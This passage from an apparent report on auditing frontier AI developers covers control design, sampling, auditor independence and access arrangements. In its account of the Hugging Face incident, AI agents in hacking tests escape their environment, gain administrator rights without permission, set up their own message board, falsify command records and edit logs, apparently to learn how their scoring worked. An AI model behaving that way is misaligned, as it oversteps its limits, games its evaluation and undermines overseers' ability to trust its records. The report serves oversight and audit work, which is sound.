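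AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took on the post at about the time the company revised its policy in October 2024. In Schuett's scheme a chief scientist heads the first line, so Kaplan was both leading research and approving its results. One advantage is that colleagues may find it harder to ignore a co-founder than a recently hired compliance manager. But his standing also made an independent check on his decisions more important.

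The trust provides some of that check. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval to appoint the reviewers. These reviews examine Anthropic's reasoning about risk. They don't test whether its controls worked throughout the year, which is the job of internal audit. Schuett did not find an internal audit function at any frontier developer when he revised his paper in 2024. He noted that Anthropic had a team whose job was to show how its alignment strategies could fail, and suggested that technically skilled internal auditors could do similar work.

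OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, gave the board power to overrule senior management on certain decisions. OpenAI also announced a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company, and in 2024 it formed a Safety and Security Committee of its board. According to Schuett, the company still lacked an internal team to tell directors whether its risk management worked. The outside assessors it engaged in November 2026 cannot fully replace such a team, because they examine models and safeguards rather than the organisation.

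Google DeepMind is in a different position because it belongs to Alphabet, which has long had internal auditors. In his earlier paper, Schuett wrote that internal audit teams at big technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society. Alphabet may therefore need to give its auditors the expertise and mandate to examine those risks, rather than create a new department. Schuett also described Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with the company's AI principles, which would make it a poor substitute for a team that checks all the company's risk controls. Meta, another large listed company, could probably extend its internal audit in the same way. It declined to sign the Code, so commitment 8 does not bind it.

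xAI signed the Code's safety and security chapter and therefore accepted commitment 8. An auditor would need the document in which it allocates these responsibilities, and would then ask whether the people it names have the time and authority to carry them out.

All five companies signed the Accord, which calls for internal checking teams, and are due to form them by the end of 2026. A company could probably keep this promise with a compliance team that reports to its head of risk. That team could do useful work, but nobody would independently check the head of risk. When a company announces its team, the most informative detail will be who can dismiss the team's leader.

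### Objections and replies

Managers may worry that internal audit will slow releases, and Schuett accepts that it could. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work and delayed the release by several more weeks or months. He replies that haste can also be expensive, citing the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak, because a review of catastrophic risks would not necessarily have caught an embarrassing error in a chatbot advertisement.

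Internal audit can examine past releases and the controls around them, and leave the decision on the next model to the head of risk. It will then sometimes find a mistake only after the model is in use. A company can accept that delay for most failures, but it may want a check beforehand for the few it could never reverse, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

Few people understand both frontier AI and internal auditing. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance specialists in auditing, and Gomez and colleagues would bring in outside specialists for difficult reviews. Neither approach produces many experts quickly, and the external auditors will want to hire the same people. The shortage matters least for governance reviews, because an experienced auditor with no background in machine learning can still discover, for example, that an officer signed an assessment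 after the release.

Independence is harder to secure in a company dominated by its founders. Senior managers can influence internal auditors informally even when the auditors formally report directly to the board, and Schuett calls independence an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. The board may also be weak. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information, but some of those responsible for the dismissal had to resign after criticism inside and outside the company. Schuett doubts that anyone can tell what internal audit would have changed.

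Better information might have helped those directors make their case, but would not have given them more support among the staff. Similarly, if a founder has enough votes to replace the board, internal auditors who report to the board are only as independent as the founder allows. An external auditor is a useful complement because Illinois requires the company to publish a redacted copy of her report, so the founder can't keep all of it private. But the company chooses and pays her, so her independence is also limited.

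Directors may also lack the technical knowledge to judge what they hear. They can ask without technical expertise whether the officer refused a release, who overruled her and which findings are overdue. But Equifax shows how a board could receive reassuring answers while the technical controls fail. At least one member of the committee should therefore be able to challenge a test result, or the committee should have its own adviser with the time and access to do so. If management chooses that adviser, the directors will again depend on the people they oversee.

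## Controls that leave evidence

A commitment becomes a control when a named person must take a defined step on defined occasions and the step leaves a record. Suppose the invented company's framework covers internal use, as the Illinois Act requires, by promising, "No model enters wide internal use without a risk assessment signed by the head of risk." An auditor cannot test this promise until the company decides what counts as wide use, who does each step, and where the record is kept. The details and figures of the control below are invented.

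### Building one control

The trigger has to define "wide" use. Counting only the employees with access would probably have missed the model behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which, according to OpenAI, was a research prototype that only a small number of its staff used. Yet *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the hacking tests in which the break-in began launched tens of thousands of AI agents. The company therefore counts use as wide if 50 employees can reach the model, if more than 500 copies run at once, or if the model can change company systems without a person approving each step.

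The risk assessment depends on test results, so the company has to exempt tests from sign-off. The exemption applies only in a closed environment that security staff have searched for ways out within the past 30 days. Without that condition, it would cover the situation in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

Once a team wants wide use, the control has five steps:

1. The research lead requests access in the company's access system, which records the time and the model's fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them.
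2. The evaluation team tests that version and stores the settings and raw output.
3. The research lead drafts the assessment, and anyone who worked on the tests may attach an objection.
4. The head of risk signs or refuses. She gives her reasons in writing and answers each objection.
5. The access system checks the signature, compares the fingerprint in the assessment with the model's, and opens access only if they match.

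The head of risk is responsible for the whole control, including the steps other people carry out. She names a deputy in advance, because staff will be tempted to bypass the rule if a launch falls during her holiday.

The only exception is that the chief technology officer may open access for 72 hours without a signature, for example to let a new model help repair a security flaw. He writes down the reason, the system notifies the board's risk committee, and access closes automatically when the time is up. Using the exception this way is not a deviation. But if ten of the year's 14 models entered wide use through it, an auditor should report that it has become the usual route.

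Finally, the company needs a list of every occasion on which the control should have run, which auditors call the population. As with releases, the folder of signed assessments cannot supply this list. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, describes the same problem in accounting. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales can start from the shipping documents, because those sales are not in the sales records. The AI developer can use its computing cluster's log, which shows each model that ran and how many copies. If the cluster ran 600 copies of a model that never appeared in the access system, someone bypassed the control.

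### How an auditor tests it

The auditor would probably begin with a walkthrough. As the PCAOB describes it for financial controls, she follows one case from start to finish, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks them at each important point what they think the procedure requires. She might choose a model that entered wide use in April and ask the engineers what they would have done after retraining it the day after the signature. If they would have kept the old assessment, she has found a flaw in the design, or at least in how staff understand it.

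An auditor can usually judge whether a control is designed effectively from a walkthrough, but she needs to test more cases to judge whether it operated all year. The PCAOB ranks the available tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, and the table lists them from least to most.

| Test | What the auditor does here | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks the head of risk how she reaches a decision | The difference between the rule and her habits |
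| Observation | Watches her review one assessment | Carelessness on days when nobody is watching |
| Inspection | Reads assessments and compares their times with the access log | Signatures that she gave without reading |
| Re-performance | Recalculates the scores from the raw output, compares the fingerprints and repeats the head of risk's check | Weaknesses in the tests themselves |

The PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient evidence that a control is effective, so an interview with the head of risk cannot replace the records.

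The fifth step is automated, which reduces the auditor's work. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones, as long as the company controls the underlying computer systems well. The auditor can try a few requests with a missing signature or a wrong fingerprint, then concentrate on who can change the access system. She should also consider whether AI agents can change it, because OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights over an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

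Some assessments may be missing altogether. When an auditor of financial accounts can't find the documents for an item, the PCAOB expects her to ask whether her conclusion would change if she counted the item as wrong. If it would, she looks for other evidence. She also considers what the reason for the gap implies about the honesty of management or staff. The same approach would work here, since an assessment could be missing because a disk failed or because someone deleted the folder.

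### How many cases are enough

The auditor can check all 14 models on the list, but other controls run far more often. If a manager has to approve each employee's access to model weights, and the company grants such access 6,000 times a year, the auditor would test a random sample.

If a share p of all cases deviates from the rule, the chance that n randomly chosen cases from a large population all pass is (1 − p)^n. For example, if one grant in ten lacks approval, an auditor who tests 25 grants has a probability of 0.9^25, or about 7 per cent, of finding no failures.

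To exclude a 10 per cent deviation rate at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor needs to test 29 cases and find no deviations. If the true rate were 10 per cent, she would find none in 29 cases only 4.7 per cent of the time, which is below the 5 per cent threshold. With 28 cases, the chance would be 5.2 per cent. To find the sample size for another rate p, she divides the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 1 − p and rounds up.

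| True deviation rate | Chance that 25 cases all pass | Clean cases needed to exclude this rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 14 |
| 10% | 7% | 29 |
| 5% | 28% | 59 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |

The deviation rate an auditor can tolerate depends on what other evidence she has. The PCAOB suggests that 5 per cent or less might be reasonable when she wants to rely heavily on the control and has no evidence besides the sample, and 10 per cent or more when she relies on the control less or has other tests. Halving the tolerable rate roughly doubles the sample. If she wants to exclude a 10 per cent rate even after finding one deviation, she has to plan for 46 cases instead of 29.

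The formula is only approximate when the population is small. The invented company in the earlier example made 40 releases, and three of them broke the rule. An auditor who picked five at random would miss all three about 66 per cent of the time. If she picked 25, she would miss all three less than 5 per cent of the time, but she might as well check all 40.

Random sampling also treats every deviation alike. A 1 per cent failure rate among 6,000 grants means 60 people with unapproved access, and one of them might have copied the weights of the company's most dangerous model. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to individually examine any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same by checking every grant of access to the most capable models and sampling the rest.

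### Controls that rarely run

A company may have to respond to a crossed capability threshold only once every two years. Suppose it has done so three times and the response worked each time. An auditor who examines all three cases knows what happened, without any uncertainty from sampling, but she knows much less about whether the next response will work. A procedure that fails half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times in a row. Gathering 29 clean cases could take half a century, and if the threshold has never been crossed, the auditor has no cases to examine.

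She should still examine every real case, including those where staff decided not to act. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

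For a rule about stopping dangerous runs, the audit population should be every alert that gave someone a reason to consider stopping. A list of stopped evaluations would omit OpenAI's decision of 27 June, which a list of alerts would include. For each alert, the company should record who decided, which rule they applied, what they knew and whom they told. Recording whom they told matters because, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July.

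Tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through how they would handle an invented emergency, can partly make up for a lack of real cases. Gomez and colleagues include the results in the evidence for a review of incident response. Their sample audit plan allows 80 days for that review, partly because nobody has yet tested the incident response capability.

A live drill provides stronger evidence. If the threshold for biological risk is 60 per cent, internal audit could, with the board's consent, enter a false score of 71 per cent into the results system on a Friday evening. It would then time how long it takes for the head of risk to hear about the score and for engineers to restrict access to the model. If they need 30 hours to find someone with the right permissions, the company has found a fault it would probably have missed by reading the procedure. A drill is less useful for testing whether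 executives would accept a costly delay, because they lose little by obeying the rule in a rehearsal.

The auditor should also review the design for ways the response could fail. A team might rerun a test until the score falls below the threshold, or the only person who can restrict access might be the product manager whose launch depends on that access. If the auditor's conclusion rests on design and drills alone, the auditor should say so in the report, because readers might otherwise assume that the control had worked in a real case.

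### The records to start first

A company should start keeping the records below before it finishes designing its controls. It can write a missing policy a year late, but it can't recreate objections or test settings that nobody recorded at the time. Most of the tests come from an appendix in which Gomez and colleagues match evidence to each phase of a model's life.

| Record | What the company cannot reconstruct later | How an auditor could use it |
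|---|---|---|
| Minutes of risk decisions, with dissent | What people knew, and who objected | Look for models that went ahead despite unresolved concerns |
| Model versions and fingerprints | Which version staff tested | Confirm that the tested and deployed versions are identical |
| Safeguard versions and change logs | Which filters were active on a given day | Look for changes that nobody authorised |
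| Evaluation settings and raw output | How hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities | Recalculate the score or repeat the test |
| Access logs | Which people and agents used a model, and when | Investigate attacks that the company blocked |
| Exceptions and refusals | How often the rule gave way, and how often it held | Find cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release |

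Companies also need to stop deleting some of what they already collect. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which investigators can't analyse an incident properly because the company deleted the relevant conversations under its normal retention rules. The suggested remedy is to keep flagged sessions for a period such as 90 days. That may be enough for an investigation that starts promptly, but a log from January would be gone by May, long before an annual auditor asked for it. The company could copy the entries that support a control into a separate audit file, after checking what privacy law allows.

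### What investigators could learn from OpenAI's records

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how much depends on such records. Wijk and colleagues, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had agreed with the company on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They did not judge OpenAI against any criteria, so their work was not an audit.

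The investigators began with about 80 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI then added about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The message board data arrived late on the last day of the first visit. By the end of the second visit, the investigators had worked through about 285 transcripts, which contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, so the selection could easily miss agents whose involvement was less obvious.

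For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search, for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and the probable agent for another six. Auditors use the same method when they start from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales. By the sampling arithmetic above, one failure in 100 means, at 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 5 per cent of messages came from agents outside the collection.

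With these records, Wijk and colleagues could establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also identify the two models responsible for nearly all of the attack and follow the agents' reasoning, which suggested that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scoring worked.

Other gaps remained:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them within the limits of time and computing power, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times.
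- Most transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because the test environment had reset itself.
- In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what a command did or returned. The falsifications that the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by the day before, so they might have deleted or changed messages.

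Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism had recorded. A company should likewise keep the records of its controls where neither the staff nor the models under examination can change them.

The agreed scope excluded the questions closest to an audit, which were whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether it had responded well. The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

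The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read them and could check only part of the results. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). He and his colleagues still say they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI.

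OpenAI planned a two-day investigation but extended it, largely because the first collections were incomplete and their origins unclear. If the investigators had received a full list of the agents and exact times on the first day, they could probably have spent much more of their time on the seven questions, although the transcripts would have been just as long.

### Whether documentation displaces safety work

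Safety researchers may object that keeping records takes time away from making models safer. They have a point, because few people understand the tests, and those same people would have to document them. Anthropic's experience with its three-month evaluation deadline also suggests that an easily audited rule can make the work worse.

How much time the records take depends on how the company collects them. If the head of risk and the research lead together spend three extra hours on each of 14 assessments, the company loses 42 hours a year. The access system and the test software can store versions, settings and times without anyone filling in a form, once engineers have set this up. By contrast, if 30 researchers each spend two hours a week on forms for 46 weeks, they lose 2,760 hours, or about one and a half full-time jobs. (These figures are assumptions.)

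Under the PCAOB's rules for financial controls, auditors test the controls that matter to their conclusion and can skip redundant ones, unless redundancy is itself the aim. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several independent controls, because agents may defeat any single one. Under the same rules, auditors of frontier AI could therefore skip fewer controls, since they would have to test the backups as well as the main control.

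People who expect outsiders to read their records may write less down. If a researcher keeps an objection to herself, the head of risk decides with less information. The company can reduce this danger by protecting people who dissent and by recording the answer next to each objection, so that the minutes don't suggest everyone ignored it. These steps may not remove the danger entirely, especially if lawyers begin to edit the minutes.

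The objection applies most strongly to documents that staff produce only for the auditor. OpenAI needed transcripts, access logs and exact times to understand its own incident, and would have needed them even without an external audit. Once a year, the head of risk could ask who, apart from internal audit, had used each type of record. If nobody had, and no commitment or law required it, staff could stop producing it.

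## Choosing the auditor and arranging access

An auditor needs access to the developer's records, and few people are qualified to judge them. Accounting firms, organisations that evaluate AI models, and certification bodies could each do part of the Illinois audit, but none yet has both the auditing method and the technical knowledge, so a developer will probably need a group of them.

### Who could sign the audit

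Accounting firms routinely test companies against stated controls, which is most of what the Illinois audit involves. James and Chase Malackowski argue in The Korea Times that these firms will easily hire technical talent but will struggle to fit it into a method that satisfies both auditing standards and independence rules. The Malackowskis helped found an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the question. The firms also need to start early, because Illinois requires experience of working with frontier safety experts, and a firm that hires its first one in December 2027 will have little of that experience.

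Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research understand the models, but they have mostly tested models and have seldom attested that an organisation followed its own rules. They are also small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, and that all the dedicated evaluators, including government institutes, together employed only a few hundred people.

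Many of these organisations have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The Illinois Act bars only a financial interest, although the Malackowskis claim that it forbids research relationships too. A joint research project that involves no money or shares would probably not disqualify an evaluator, but the evaluator might have to disclose it as a conflict of interest.

Certification bodies know how to audit information security, so they could examine how a developer protects its model weights. Brundage and colleagues consider conventional security auditing mature, but say that assessment of threats specific to AI, including the theft of weights, is far less developed. Certifying companies against a general standard is also poor preparation for judging whether a head of risk had good grounds to release a model.

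In a consortium, an accounting firm could compare the invented company's 40 releases with its deployment log, an evaluation organisation could repeat the biology tests, and a security firm could check who can copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues expect such combinations to be common in the near to medium term. They want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, because without one, responsibility can become diluted and the quality of the work uneven. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature, which makes it harder for a respected firm to act as a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. The lead auditor still needs a colleague who can challenge the biologists, because otherwise she will be signing for results she can't judge.

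By December 2026, the evaluation organisations had made the clearest preparations. METR, Transluce, AVERI, RAND and four others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the evaluator's identity and independence, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. None of this commits anyone to sign an Illinois audit, and the Act doesn't oblige anyone to offer one, so a developer should ask accounting firms, certifiers and evaluators whether they would.

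### Independence rules compared

Illinois has two short rules on auditor independence, while California's AB 1405 has a longer list. The table uses the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| Question | Illinois | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| May the auditor have a financial interest in the company? | No, and the company may not have one in the auditor | No, if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence; the same applies to business, employment and other ties |
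| May the fee depend on the result? | No | The listed rules don't mention it, but they allow reasonable pay |
| May the auditor judge her own earlier work? | No explicit rule | No, if she materially designed, developed, implemented or operated it |
| May former employees of the company take part? | No explicit rule | Not if they had material responsibility for the subject, or took a material part in it, during the past 12 months |
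| May the auditor's staff seek a job at the company? | No explicit rule | Not while they are taking part in the audit |

California treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. Under SB 813, the state must also consider whether an independent verification organization (IVO) is operationally independent of the company it assesses. The text of that law on GovBuddy, a site that tracks legislation, allows payment at market rates but not payment that depends on the result.

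The California rules would apply to an Illinois audit only if a registered auditor also tested compliance with California law. They can still help a developer choose an auditor now, because Illinois leaves much open, including the definition of "financial interest". Shares in the developer clearly count, but it's unclear whether an index fund that holds shares in the developer's parent company does. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company and disclose indirect ones, and that everyone else on the audit disclose their shares. A total ban might exclude too many experts, since former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares at short notice.

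Before passing the bill, California legislators weakened a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets an auditor join the company as soon as the audit ends, as long as the two sides didn't discuss the job during the audit. Brundage and colleagues want a cooling-off period for moves in both directions between auditors and the companies they audit.

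### An evaluator with ties to the company

Suppose an evaluation organisation uses the invented company's models free of charge for its own research, and in 2027 also advises the company on its framework. Can it sign the audit in 2028?

Free access can be worth a lot. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want companies to provide enough credits for the audit itself, since the auditor needs them to do the work. Credits for the auditor's own research are closer to a gift that the company can withdraw.

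An evaluator that receives free model credits from the company might pass Illinois's test, because "financial interest" more naturally suggests shares or a loan than free use of a model, although a court could decide otherwise. But if the company hinted that it would end the credits after a bad report, it would come close to making payment depend on the result. California's test is broader because it includes any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. An evaluator whose research would stop without the credits would probably fail it.

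An evaluator that advised on the framework could also end up reviewing its own work. Illinois has no explicit rule against this, but audits there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", and someone could argue that these include the accountants' ban on self-review. In California, whether the advice is a problem would depend on how much the evaluator contributed. Comments on a published draft are probably harmless. But if the evaluator chose the biology test and set the threshold at 60 per cent, it would have to judge its own design when it assessed whether the control could work, and even an honest evaluator would find it awkward to report that its test measured the wrong thing.

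The company would do better to keep this evaluator as an adviser and find another lead auditor. The evaluator could perhaps still run a test it didn't help design, if the report disclosed its ties. Subcontracting won't resolve every conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer's recent employees could work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task. But if a researcher left the company's biology team in June 2027, California's rule would probably still keep her off an audit of that team's work until June 2028, whoever employed her.

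California's ban on self-review has no time limit, so a company that asks every leading evaluator for help with its controls in 2027 could find that none is allowed to audit them in 2028. Before it asks anyone for advice, the company should choose two possible auditors, in case one declines or discovers a conflict, and give neither any other work. The other evaluators can advise. One of the two possible auditors could probably conduct the dry run, because finding a fault is different from designing the repair, but someone else should then do the repairs.

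### Four levels of assurance

The time and access an auditor has limit what she can conclude. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their estimates, which they call highly uncertain, and the last column gives their forecast from January 2026.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion | Cost | When feasible |
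|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, interviews in several departments | That her samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving her | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and staff followed the release rule for this model | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
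| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with large investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, checks of the hardware, inspections at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |

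At AAL-2, a company could still hide a training run in a part of the business that the auditor didn't sample. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. Brundage and colleagues connect AAL-4 with the checks countries use for arms control treaties, and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

In January, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-2 probably became technically feasible during 2026, since OpenAI agreed in November to give outside assessors much of the access it requires. The organisational side of AAL-2, which includes decision records and interviews, has been practised less.

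The Illinois audit most resembles AAL-2, but this is an inference, because the Act names no level. The auditor has to explain deviations and assess internal controls in detail, which would be hard to do in three weeks with a few documents. She also has to find gaps between the company's policy and its practice, which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect only at AAL-2 and above. However, the Act doesn't mention access to models. An auditor could examine governance at AAL-2 without testing any models, or rely on the company's statements throughout and produce something closer to AAL-1.

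Companies may be tempted to choose the weaker version to save money. An audit at AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, which is at least as much as the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. The contract should therefore state the level before anyone discusses the price. Otherwise, a company that compares two bids may choose the one that involves less work.

### Arranging access, step by step

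The company first has to sort its information by how much harm a leak would do. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information that internal auditors may need, and the same division works for an outside auditor. The arrangements in the table are suggestions.

| Kind | Examples | How the auditor could see it | What the company must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Framework, safety policies, organisation chart | Copies on her own computer | A dated index of every version |
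| Procedural | Control designs, internal reports | A monitored laptop supplied by the company | Complete, unredacted copies in one place |
| Operational | Incident records, test results, interviews | On-site review and private conversations | A list of staff whom she may approach freely |
| Technical | Logs, source code, monitoring systems, models | Read-only accounts and a secure test environment | The accounts and the environment |

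Next, the company and the auditor agree on who may see what. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members can read the other side's secrets but stay out of decisions where they could exploit them. A developer could similarly allow only two named auditors to read the details of its biology tests. Export controls may also prevent some foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, so the company needs the auditors' names early. But if the company divides the material among too many people, the lead auditor may not see enough to sign the report.

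The most sensitive material stays on the company's premises, in a locked room or on an isolated computer system. A room is easy to set aside, but a secure environment for testing models takes more work because it must prevent the auditor from taking the weights and the company from watching her tests. If staff saw her new biology requests, they could train the model to refuse exactly those before next year's audit. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on such requests without the auditor's consent. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both parties during testing, but so far only on small systems that are not in production.

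Time limits on access can restrict an audit as much as limits on what the auditor may see. If the company opens its reading room for ten days of eight hours, one auditor has two hours for each of the 40 releases and no time for interviews. The contract should set hours that match the number of releases and a deadline for the company to answer the auditor's questions, such as two working days.

Limits on notes are harder to settle because an auditor who tests compliance with both states' laws could face a conflict. In Illinois the company may forbid her to keep copies, but California requires her to keep her supporting documents for at least ten years. Brundage and colleagues also want another auditor to be able to follow the work and reach a similar conclusion. One solution is to store her notes and the key documents in a sealed archive at the company or with a third party. She would hold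 the only key and a list of document fingerprints, so that she could later show that nobody had changed the files.

A confidentiality agreement should specify what the auditor may disclose as well as what she may not. It can't prevent her from describing the nature of the information she reviewed, because the Illinois report must include that description. It also shouldn't stop her staff from reporting misconduct to the authorities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who leak secrets face professional sanctions and liability under the contract, which may reassure a company more than further restrictions on access.

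Much of this has to exist before the auditor arrives. The index, the read-only accounts and the test environment depend on engineers who may be busy with the next model. The company should also have its internal auditors test the accounts. If they can't match a release with its risk assessment without calling an engineer, the outside auditor won't be able to either.

### Disputes over access and redaction

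A company may refuse a request because it considers the material irrelevant or too dangerous to show. Brundage and colleagues propose escalating such disputes quickly to senior staff and then to an independent mediator. If the company still refuses without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference, as is established practice in financial auditing. For instance, an auditor who can't see the deployment log shouldn't assume that the missing releases followed the rule. California would also require the auditor to report material gaps in the evidence.

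Redaction disputes arise later, when the report is finished. In Illinois the developer decides what to remove, within the limits of the law, and the Act gives the auditor no way to object. For example, the report might include the sentence, "The company gave Customer X a preview of a model that scored 70 per cent on biology test B, without a risk assessment." The company could probably remove the customer's name as a trade secret, and perhaps the score to protect public safety. It would have a much weaker case for removing the fact that nobody assessed the model's risks.

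The auditor can avoid many such disputes by putting her findings in the main text and confidential details in an annex. The contract could let an arbitrator settle the rest, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, but it would need to set a deadline, because the company has only 30 days from receiving the report to publish the redacted copy. If the arbitrator has ten days to decide, the two sides must bring him the dispute by day 20.

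Auditors could also tell the public whether the redactions are fair. METR did something similar for one of Anthropic's safety documents, reading the unredacted version and commenting publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. A developer gives up little by agreeing to this in advance, and readers learn whether the redacted information needs to stay secret or is merely embarrassing.

### Embedded evaluators

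Some evaluators now work inside the developers. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. The promises followed a series of attacks that AI agents carried out during tests of their hacking abilities.

Both companies had begun to act by December. Anthropic had brought in the METR team, and OpenAI had made agreements with four research organisations in November.

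According to Jefferson Public Radio, the September letter's signatories want several evaluation groups at each company, with the same access as the company's own safety staff and full control over what they publish. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to that level of access. OpenAI has brought in more groups, but it limits Apollo's conversations with employees in ways that would make little sense for its own safety staff.

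An embedded evaluator could help an Illinois auditor a great deal. The evaluator might have been present when the head of risk refused a release, while the auditor only reads the minutes six months later. But embedded teams mainly study models and safeguards, so they would have to widen their work considerably before they could sign the audit themselves. They may also become less impartial as they come to like the developer's staff. And if they help fix a fault they found, they shouldn't later audit that fix.

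### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Illinois lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who worked on both of the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a company can pay the full fee for a critical report and then hire a different auditor the next year.

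Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Brundage and colleagues list other options, including payment by insurers or an industry levy. Insurers have a strong reason to want an accurate view of the risk, since they lose money if the auditor is too lenient. However, Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such models work, and they don't recommend a particular one.

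The small number of developers makes an auditor more dependent on each one. In other fields, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's annual fees. A firm that audited all six companies that signed the White House Accord, for equal fees, and did no other work would get about 17 per cent of its income from each, which is above both thresholds. A large accounting firm wouldn't have this problem with its audit fees, but it might be reluctant to upset a developer that also buys its consulting services.

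The state could instead assign the auditor. A developer could not then shop for a lenient one, and the auditor could publish a harsh report without worrying about losing next year's contract. Developers could still pay for the audits through a fund that the state controls. Such a fund would not replace assignment, because a developer that chooses its auditor can still favour a lenient one even when someone else makes the payment.

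Developers have reasonable objections to assignment. They would have to show their most valuable secrets to people they hadn't chosen, and officials might not know which evaluator understands a particular model. With so few evaluators, the state could run out of candidates who are competent and free of conflicts. Officials may also have interests of their own, for example if a governor has publicly praised or attacked the company. As a compromise, the developer could name three qualified auditors and the state could pick one by lot. The developer could then no longer be sure of getting the most lenient evaluator, although it could still leave the strictest off its list.

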